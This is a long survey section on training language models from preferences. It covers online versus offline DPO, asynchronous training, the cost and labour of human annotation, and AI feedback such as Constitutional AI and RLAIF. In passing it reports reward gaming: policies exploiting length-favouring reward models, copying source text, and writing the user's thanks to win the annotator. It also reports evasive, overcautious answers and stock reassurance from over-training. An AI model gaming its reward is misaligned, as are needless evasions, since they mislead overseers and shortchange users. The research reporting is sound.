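Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to summarise, either on-policy, for five rounds with new samples, or off-policy, for five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, while the off-policy version stalled early and got worse after the first pass. In a chat experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, which was higher than after the first on-policy round (39.8%) but lower than after the second (43.2%) and third (45.4%). These tests match the theory's predictions only loosely, because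 the on-policy summarisation runs received five times as many judgements. They show that new samples improve a policy more than repeated passes over old ones, but do not measure how many judgements a developer would save.

The shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues is harder for the theory to explain. A shuffled record of an online run contains all the informative late samples, so a learner that made full use of its data should do well on it, but most of their policies did not. Part of the online advantage must therefore come from how gradient training uses the data rather than how much information the data contain. Coverage may matter more for larger models and for losses that train the model to imitate the better response, since shuffled data came closer to matching online training in both cases.

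### How fresh the samples need to be

If light shuffling does no harm, a policy may not need new samples after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by varying how often the model generating responses received the latest weights. They call the settings between offline and online "semi-online". They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on real users' prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses.

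| Training method | Updates between synchronisations | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never synchronised | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
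| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled and come from an older GPT-4 judge, while GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

On mathematics, synchronising every 100 updates worked as well as synchronising after every update, within the margin of error. Offline DPO produced about half the gain. On chat, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all. An interval of 10 was almost level with online DPO on AlpacaEval but 7 points behind on Arena-Hard, so these results don't establish that semi-online and online training are equivalent for chat. Some of the gain in chat scores may also come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long answers. Responses grew longer during training, and the researchers countered this only by adjusting for length when they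 chose which checkpoint to keep.

Asynchronous training is possible because a policy can learn from slightly old samples. In synchronous training, the processors that generate text and those that update the weights take turns, so each group sits idle while the other works. A developer can instead use the same processors for both jobs, but software built for training generates text slowly. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a library built for generation produced text 12 times as fast as a popular training library. They ran the two jobs simultaneously on separate processors, so that while the policy trained on one batch, the generating processors wrote the next with slightly older weights.

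Asynchronous training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarisation was about 25% faster than synchronous training and reached the same win rate. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster and matched the synchronous version in GPT-4's evaluation. On grade-school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model trained 68% faster with equal accuracy.

To test how old samples can be, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the summarisation policy generate between 1 and 64 batches at a time, then train on all of them before generating more. Two batches worked almost as well as one, and performance fell gradually beyond that. PPO was the best method with entirely fresh samples but deteriorated quickly as they aged. Online DPO was the most robust, and at 64 batches it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Comparing two responses per prompt may explain this advantage. Seeing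 two responses can't explain it alone, because imitating the better of the two was not robust. Larger policies were also more robust to older samples, but larger reward models made no difference.

Training PPO on old samples slowed its progress but didn't change the win rate it reached at a given KL divergence. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, fully offline policies had lower win rates at the same KL divergence.

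Later work has shown that a sample's age in updates is an incomplete measure. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with different synchronisation intervals and learning rates, and looked for sudden collapses in reward. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval, so doubling the interval from 16 to 32 updates would roughly halve it. This makes sense because the mismatch depends on how far the weights have moved since the samples were written, and a larger learning rate moves them further in each update.

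A lower learning rate can also hide the problem by delaying the collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate could merely double that number. A long stretch of rising reward therefore does not show that a setup is stable. Song and colleagues recommend testing a chosen combination for as long as the real run will last. They used plain GRPO without correction for old samples, so their limits may not apply to other methods.

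In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the instability to the probability ratios that correct for old samples. As the policy moves, a few responses acquire very large ratios and dominate the update. They track this with the effective sample size, which is usually the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 responses have weight 1 and one has weight 50, the batch of 100 is equivalent to about 9 equally weighted responses. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number falls and chooses a baseline that minimises the noise. Training stayed stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

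Two other approaches suggest that engineering can partly remove the trade-off between speed and freshness. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports a method designed for old samples that equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code while using fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that generates and trains at the same time, yet uses only samples from the current policy. Reasoning models have the most to gain from such solutions because, as Lambert notes, one very long answer can delay a whole synchronous batch.

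All these experiments concern the age of the responses, not the age of the human judgements. Some checked answers with a program, which never goes out of date, and the chat and summarisation experiments used fixed reward models. The results therefore don't show how often people need to supply new comparisons.

### What a fixed dataset can still offer

Offline training needs no text generation during the run, and developers can inspect the data beforehand, reuse them and repeat an experiment exactly. It also produced gains in all the comparisons above. The evidence from Tang and colleagues suggests that developers could improve it with little extra effort by sampling the pairs from the model about to be trained, or one close to it, instead of from an unrelated model. Repeating this every so often turns offline training into periodic collection, which lies between the offline and online approaches.

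Another improvement starts from the separate reward model, the second difference in Tang and colleagues' design. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that this model accounts for a substantial part of the online advantage. A reward model can't contain more information than the dataset it was trained on, but they argue that it extracts that information more reliably than a policy does. It reduces a response to one number through a small output layer, whereas DPO has to express the same preference through the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. When they flipped labels at random, a DPO policy could memorise all the false labels, but a reward model built on the same network could not.

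Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the fixed dataset and uses its predicted probabilities to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO treats the annotator's choice as 100% certain. DP3O instead trains the policy toward

target = α + (1 − α) × p

where p is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better, and α sets how much to trust the original label. If p is 60% and α is 0.5, the target is 80%. Once the policy's implied probability passes 80%, the update reverses. The policy therefore has a finite reward gap to aim for, which ordinary DPO lacks.

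Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a golden reward model as judge. Iterative DPO, their online method, had three rounds, each using new samples for a third of the prompts. The win rates below average the results against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Win rate, clean labels (%) | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped (%) | Win rate, 45% flipped (%) |
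|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap to iterative DPO in 42% less time. A difference of almost 5 points remains, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Fresh samples are a plausible reason for the difference, and Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data also support this explanation. A separate reward model labeled those pairs, yet offline training on them still fell short on most datasets. The experiment used only hard labels, so it did not test the benefit of using probabilities instead.

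DP3O's advantage on larger models was modest. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 17.6% with Mistral 7B, against 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, against 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues took the scores of the competing methods from an earlier paper, so small differences in setup could account for some of the lead. In a direct comparison on Mistral 7B, they found that DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the computing time.

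The results with flipped labels show a risk of online training. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still improved from round to round but finished behind DP3O. At 45%, when the labels were barely better than chance, its win rate fell in every round, from 19% to 13% to 11%, and it ended far worse than the model it started from. Offline DPO gained almost nothing from such labels but did little damage. Iterative DPO probably did more damage because it generated eight responses per prompt and kept the pair with the largest predicted difference, which favours responses that the reward model misjudges badly. The next round started from a policy trained on those mistakes.

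## Collecting human judgements during training: rounds, delays and prices

Suppose people had to judge a batch of 128 pairs of responses before every policy update. If each comparison takes two minutes and 40 annotators are on duty, a batch takes more than six minutes, during which the training processors sit idle. The processors also sit idle on nights and weekends, so 2,000 updates take over five weeks. Developers therefore rarely ask people at every step. They collect human judgements in rounds and use a reward model to score responses in between, or they have an AI model do the judging, which is far cheaper.

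Lambert names two main difficulties with preference data: they are expensive and complex to collect, and they require responses from the model being trained. The second makes collection a recurring expense, because comparisons go out of date as the model changes.

### From a live queue to batches

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried to avoid waiting by always keeping a queue of at least 1,000 unanswered questions at Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. The queue kept the annotators busy but made their feedback older. The summarisation runs used 60,000 labels and 2 million generated summaries, so 1,000 labels correspond to roughly 33,000 summaries, or 65 batches. The policy had therefore typically trained on about 65 more batches by the time an answer came back.

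A bug in any part of the system also broke the whole run. Scale reworked its quality checks to return answers quickly, but the quality of the labels still fell. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some annotators apparently treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Annotators preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers did not notice the copying problem during training and blamed the online schedule for making quality control harder.

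*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI switched to batches the following year. The team also worked much more closely with annotators, through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In the earlier project, annotators had matched the researchers' choice on only 46% of Reddit summaries, but they were choosing among four summaries instead of two, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 77%. Closer supervision, which batches left time for, probably accounts for much of the improvement.

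### The steps of a round

The procedure at OpenAI in 2020 shows what a round involves.

1. The developer chooses prompts and generates responses. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and several other sources. In chat programmes, annotators often write the prompts themselves, so the model has to answer them live.
2. Researchers write the instructions. The OpenAI team first judged many summaries itself, then hired a few annotators to try the task, and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group.
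3. Annotators train and then label. New recruits completed a paid course on a shared set of summaries, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with it often enough. Before each comparison, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This revealed ambiguities but added time.
4. Researchers check the labels. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team compare people's answers. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so that a change in the results would reveal a drift in annotators' standards.
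5. The developer retrains the reward model and then the policy. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, which is ten days on 32 processors.
6. The developer releases the new policy to the annotators, and the next round begins.

Recruitment and instructions cause most of the delay in the first round. In later rounds, the delay comes from labelling, checking and retraining. Annotators can keep working with the old policy while the new one trains, but some of the next batch of judgements will cover outputs from a model that the developer is about to replace.

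Slow text generation also increases wage costs. Anthropic collected some of its early data with a system that generated 16 responses at a time and used a reward model to select among them. Annotators pointed out that this slowed each conversation, so the company raised their pay.

### Four programmes from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and compare responses for InstructGPT. They took a screening test that measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

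InstructGPT annotators each ranked four to nine responses to a prompt to save reading time. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

Anthropic used shorter cycles. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the reward model and policy roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. They showed annotators several versions of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes any one version's responses more alike. Quality control was light, and the researchers did not measure agreement as part of it.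 They identified the roughly 20 workers who had supplied about 80% of the data, and decided whom to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They later found that annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer comparisons train a better policy than the same number of old ones. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. They trained a second on the same number, drawn equally from the initial model, the system that picked among many responses, and the weekly policies. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. This is important evidence that renewing human judgements helps even when the number of comparisons is fixed, because the previous experiments on fresh samples used programs or fixed reward models as judges. The experiment does not isolate the effect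 of weekly updates, since only a third of the second dataset came from the weekly policies. The annotators probably also improved during the project, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected far more comparisons, 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches, or about 100,000 a week on average. If each comparison took two minutes, a weekly batch would occupy 84 people full-time. The real workforce was probably larger, because annotators also wrote the prompts and held conversations that averaged about four turns.

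Meta trained five successive versions of the policy with this feedback, so not every batch led to a new version. The third version learned only from the most recent responses, those generated by the second, and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta corrected this by also training on the best responses from all earlier versions.

Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that in each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO because they came from models closer to the current policy. Annotators could also create a third, still better response to the same prompt by editing the better response or telling the model how to improve it. As the model improved, Meta asked for harder prompts that targeted the model's remaining weaknesses.

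Meta's annotators recorded whether the chosen response was significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better than the other. Meta trained only on the first two groups, so it paid for many comparisons that it did not use. For very long documents, it relied almost entirely on training examples written by earlier Llama models, because people found reading the documents too slow and tedious.

### The price of one job

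According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the prohibitive cost of human feedback is what led Guo and colleagues to use a language model as annotator. They saw a visible change in their policy after about 256,000 samples, or 2,000 batches of 128. A rough calculation gives the cost of having people do the same work. It assumes that a comparison takes two minutes, that annotators earn $20 an hour, and that 40 of them each work 40 hours a week:

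- 256,000 comparisons × 2 minutes = about 8,500 hours
- 8,500 hours ÷ 1,600 hours a week = 5.3 weeks
- 8,500 hours × $20 = about $170,000

Two minutes per judgement is plausible but far from certain. Stiennon and colleagues needed "thousands of labeler hours" for about 65,000 comparisons of short summaries, and 2,000 hours would be just under two minutes per comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), $1,000 at $18 an hour paid for 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings of single responses, or about half a minute per judgement.

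Pay varies just as widely. Surge AI has paid annotators around $30 an hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, advertised for "recreation workers" at $60 to $80 an hour, according to Fast Company Middle East. The table uses the middle of that range, $70, as an expert rate, and includes a case in which experts need ten minutes because the responses are harder to judge.

| Time per comparison | Pay per hour | Total hours | Weeks for 40 people | Wages |
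|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $18 | 2,100 | 1.3 | $38,000 |
| 2 minutes | $20 | 8,500 | 5.3 | $171,000 |
| 2 minutes | $30 | 8,500 | 5.3 | $256,000 |
| 2 minutes | $70 | 8,500 | 5.3 | $597,000 |
| 10 minutes | $70 | 42,700 | 26.7 | $3.0 million |

These figures cover only wages, and exclude recruitment, training, repeated questions for quality control and the supplier's margin. Guo and colleagues' longest runs, with 1.5 million judgements, would have taken 40 people 31 weeks and cost $1 million at the original rates.

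A large AI company could easily afford $170,000, but the five-week delay is harder to accept, especially since developers usually try several settings before they find one that works. Each trial produces a different policy with different responses, so a fully online method would need new judgements every time. Hiring more people shortens the wait but makes it harder to train them and check their work.

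The cost of expert judgements is also a serious obstacle. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write plans for alignment experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the expert. The paper uses direct training on the expert's scores as a benchmark for the best possible performance, but describes it as impractical for training language models. If such training needed 100,000 scores, and human researchers spent an hour on each plan at $70 an hour, the scores would cost $7 million and take 40 people more than a year. The paper's methods instead use the expert's written comments to try to learn more from each judgement.

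### Who does the work

As models have improved, AI companies have looked for annotators with specialised knowledge. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature on the industry, says Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, dismissed older suppliers as "body shops" that tried to make up for poor work with numbers. Surge recruited more selectively and paid better. It reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with Scale's $870 million.

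Estimates of total spending are less reliable. The Online Journalism Awards entry for *The invisible labor of AI* puts the cost of the data and workers that Mercor supplies to AI companies at an estimated $10 billion a year. This is about ten times Surge's revenue and equal to Mercor's reported valuation in 2025, so the estimate may cover the whole market or confuse Mercor's valuation with annual spending. None of these sums shows how much companies spend on preference pairs, because the suppliers also sell many other kinds of training data.

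Better hourly pay has not made the work secure. *Feeding the machine* reports that workers in California have sued both Surge and Scale, alleging that the companies owe them wages and wrongly classified them as independent contractors rather than employees. AI Productivity, a website that summarises AI news, quotes workers on a Meta project that the company had since ended. They felt trapped, and one said workers had wanted to boycott the project but were "not in a financial place to do so".

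Insecure work can also affect the data. Every new annotator needs training, and Stiennon and colleagues, who kept their best annotators throughout their project, warn that standards can drift as people join or gain experience. A supplier that hires a workforce for one project and dismisses it afterwards loses that continuity. According to Fast Company Middle East, AI companies protect themselves partly by ordering data from several suppliers and comparing the results. This helps them find bad batches but means paying for some work twice.

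### What more labels buy

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but each gain costs more than the last. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If the trend continued, the next doubling would require another 64,000 comparisons, or about $43,000 in wages at two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour. The one after that would cost about $85,000 for the same improvement. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy more, by about 1.8 points, and needed no new labels.

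Meta's reward models for *Llama 2* were still improving with more data when collection ended, after more than a million comparisons. But later comparisons are harder to learn from, because as the policy improves, both responses tend to be good and people have less reason to prefer one. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 81% of the time on helpfulness pairs in which one response was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible. Accuracy also fell across Bai and colleagues' three stages of collection. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs from the second stage and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies.

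Developers can pay for cleaner labels instead of more labels. At OpenAI in 2020, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But this tripled the price of each comparison, and the team usually bought one label per pair. Removing the annotators who disagreed most did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were still more useful than none. Meta discarded weak preferences for Llama 3, which suggests that cleaner labels can become more valuable than additional ones once a developer has plenty of data.

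In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found weak returns from adding training prompts without adding human judgements. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts, with a fixed reward model scoring its responses. Performance on mathematics and code rose quickly at first and then nearly stopped improving, although the reward model's scores kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. The flat results suggest that the policy had little more to learn from the reward model, which is a reason to improve the reward model with new labels.

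The same study found that enlarging the reward model's training set helped much more. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and varied the numbers of questions and solutions separately. For a dataset of a given size, more questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions, and the benefit grew almost linearly with the number of questions. This supports Meta's approach for Llama 2, where annotators judged one pair of responses at each turn so that Meta could collect as many different prompts as possible. It counts against having annotators rank many responses to one prompt, unless reading the prompt takes up most of their time.

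But the labels in that test recorded whether a solution was correct, which is less ambiguous than a preference. On a benchmark of general chat, a larger reward model produced a worse policy than a smaller one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had learned the noise in human preferences.

New prompts are not always useful. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered the policy's overall performance. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts. A developer may therefore gain more from a small number of well-chosen comparisons than from extending a contract to collect more.

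### Information in response times

Annotation software could also record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses these times to address a weakness of pooled choices, which show how many people prefer a response but not how strongly.

Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. A person's evidence moves up and down at random while drifting at an average speed v, which represents how much more that person values response A than response B. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first. The chance of choosing A is sigmoid(2bv), the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also predicts that people with strong preferences choose sooner.

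Suppose b is 1, and 70% of annotators slightly prefer A, with v = 0.5, while the other 30% strongly prefer B, with v = −2. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second only 2% of the time, so A wins 52% of all choices. A reward model trained on these choices would rank A higher, even though the average of v is −0.25, which favours B. Response times show that the second group's preference is stronger, because on average it takes about half as long to decide as the first group.

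To recover the average preference, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. With b at 1, the weight is 3 for an answer after 0.25 time units, 1 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after a full unit. They prove that this average equals the true average preference if the model holds, even when each anonymous annotator answers only once. In practice b is unknown, but they can estimate it from the fastest answers in the same data.

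The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving once they reached a certain error, no matter how much data they used. The researchers did not test the method on comparisons of language model responses, and standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

Applying it there could be difficult. The basic method assumes that all annotators are equally cautious, with the same b. Someone comparing two long answers also spends much of the time reading, so a slow choice may reflect the length of the text rather than a weak preference. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Paid annotators may also be careless, and because quick answers have the most weight, someone who clicks without reading could influence the result more than someone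 who reads closely.

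## AI models as annotators

How well a language model can replace a human annotator depends partly on how the developer words the request and reads the answer.

### From a prompt to a preference

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes an annotation procedure that Google researchers later used in online training. The prompt contains, in order, a description of the task and the criteria for a good response, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a cue such as "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be "1" or "2". The software reads the model's probability for each of these tokens and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1.

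Language models often favour a response because of its position, so the software queries the annotator in both orders and averages the results, which doubles the number of calls. Suppose the annotator gives response A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for A. An annotator that gave 0.8 to whichever response came first would average 0.5, which is no preference.

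If an AI annotator gives response A a 0.6 probability of being better than response B, a reward model can train on that probability directly. This "soft label" implies a smaller gap in reward than a plain verdict for A. Online DPO needs only a label showing which response won.

The annotator can also write out its reasoning before it chooses. Lee and colleagues asked for a short rationale, added it to the prompt, and then read the two probabilities as before. With a simple prompt, this raised agreement with human annotators on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Adding eight examples to a prompt with detailed instructions and no rationale lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The annotator's size had the largest effect. Agreement was 78.0% with PaLM 2-L, the largest model of its family, 73.8% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 62.7% with PaLM 2-XS.

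Lee and colleagues measured 78% agreement between the AI model and human annotators, but only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. These pairs are easier, so the result doesn't show that the model judges as well as people, who agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of this dataset. Guo and colleagues measured 73% with the same large model and the detailed instructions.

Developers can ask the annotator model to score one response instead of choosing between two. In Lee and colleagues' version, the model rates a response from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. A study by He and colleagues compared scores with pairwise choices from ten models, and scores agreed with people more often on every task measured.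 For Llama 3.1 405B on summaries, scores agreed with people 79% of the time and pairwise choices 73%. The test was somewhat unfair to pairwise judging because position bias still counted as error. The study averaged the agreement rates for the two response orders, rather than averaging the model's probabilities across both orders before choosing.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic researchers introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles instead, which they called a constitution. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training had five steps:

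1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. People had written about 42,000 of these prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,000.
2. The model criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
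4. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model compared them according to a random principle, and its probabilities for the two options became a soft label.
5. A reward model trained on 182,831 of these comparisons, plus 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. It then scored the policy's responses during reinforcement learning.

People therefore still made all the helpfulness judgements. The feedback was also offline in the strict sense, because the feedback model finished its comparisons before reinforcement learning began.

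When the feedback model reasoned first, it usually settled on one option in its written reasoning, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label trains the reward model toward a gap of 0.4 between the two scores, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

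Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison does not by itself show that AI annotators judge harm better than people. The human labels came from an earlier project in which annotators tended to reward evasive answers, while these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were harmless. The AI-trained assistant was almost never evasive, so it benefited from the change in instructions.

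Too much training also made the assistant harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. With human labels, the same correction would have required writing new instructions and collecting the labels again.

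### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They trained one reward model on the original human labels for existing pairs of responses and another on PaLM 2-L's labels for the same pairs, and used each to train a PaLM 2-XS policy. Human evaluators then judged the policies.

On summarisation, the AI-feedback policy beat the fine-tuned starting model in 71% of comparisons, and the human-feedback policy beat it in 73%. The two policies split evenly when compared with each other. On helpful dialogue, their win rates against the starting model were 63% and 64%, respectively. For harmlessness, evaluators rated each response separately and found 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model.

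Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length lowered their summarisation win rates to 59% and 61%, so length explained much of the improvement but not the near tie between them. The near tie is surprising because the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human choices on summaries less often (74%) than the one trained on human labels (79%).

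Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and let the annotator score each new response during training. To save computation, they used PaLM 2-XS as the annotator. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a reward model built from PaLM 2-XS labels. The direct method avoids relying on a reward model that may copy the annotator imperfectly and that goes out of date as the policy changes.

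### Online AI Feedback

Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO in 2024. Their method, Online AI Feedback, follows the basic four-step training loop, with PaLM 2-XS as the policy and PaLM 2-L as the annotator. Human raters compared the best online policy with the best offline one, which was trained on existing human preference data.

| Task | Online DPO won (%) | Tie (%) | Offline DPO won (%) |
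|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |

The result also held for two losses other than DPO's. On summarisation, online IPO won 65% of comparisons with offline IPO and lost 4%. SLiC is a related method that stops widening the gap between the two responses once it is large enough. Its online version won 71% of comparisons with its offline version and lost 2%.

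In a four-way comparison on summarisation, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties in 26%. Online DPO produced longer responses than the other methods, and length can sway raters, but it scored higher even among responses of similar length.

The developers could change the policy's behaviour by editing the annotator's prompt. In early runs on helpfulness, the policy learned to write the user's next message, which thanked it for being helpful. Telling the annotator to treat such responses as unhelpful stopped this. Guo and colleagues then tested control over length. The original prompt produced responses of about 120 tokens. Asking the annotator to favour helpful and short responses reduced this to 90, and asking for very short ones reduced it to 40. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, though even the shortest responses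 rated slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

The quality of the annotator made a large difference. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summarisation, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model.

| Annotator | Against the starting model (%) | Against offline DPO (%) | Against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82 | 36 | 50 |
| PaLM 2-S | 87 | 47 | 64 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95 | 82 | 87 |

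A weak annotator could improve a stronger policy, since choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. When PaLM 2-XS judged the responses of PaLM 2-S on helpfulness, the trained policy beat its starting point 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time.

### Separating fresh feedback from a better annotator

Guo and colleagues credit the gains to online, on-policy feedback, but their main comparison also changed the annotator. Offline DPO learned from human judgements of old responses, while online DPO learned from a large model's judgements of new ones. The amount of data also differed. Online DPO had new pairs at every step, whereas offline DPO reused the summarisation dataset's roughly 92,000 comparisons and was probably on its fifth pass through them when its win rate dropped sharply, at around 3,500 steps.

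Fresh feedback was not enough by itself to beat offline DPO. All three online policies received equally fresh judgements, but in Gemini Pro's evaluation only the one with the largest annotator did better than offline DPO. Human raters saw a smaller difference between offline DPO and the policy with the smallest annotator, PaLM 2-XS, giving them average quality scores of 3.46 and 3.41 respectively.

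One control experiment partly separates the causes. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels for the old dataset. The resulting policy beat RLAIF, which used the same reward model with reinforcement learning, but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's direct judgements. Both DPO policies trained on their own samples, and both sets of judgements came originally from PaLM 2-L, so the direct annotator's advantage over the reward model can't come from replacing people with AI.

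But the control leaves two explanations for that advantage. The reward model had been trained only on old responses, and it may also have been a poor copy of its teacher. Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, which builds reward models from the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. PaLM 2-L's weights were also fixed during training, so its advantage on new responses may come from its size and general training rather than from when it judged them.

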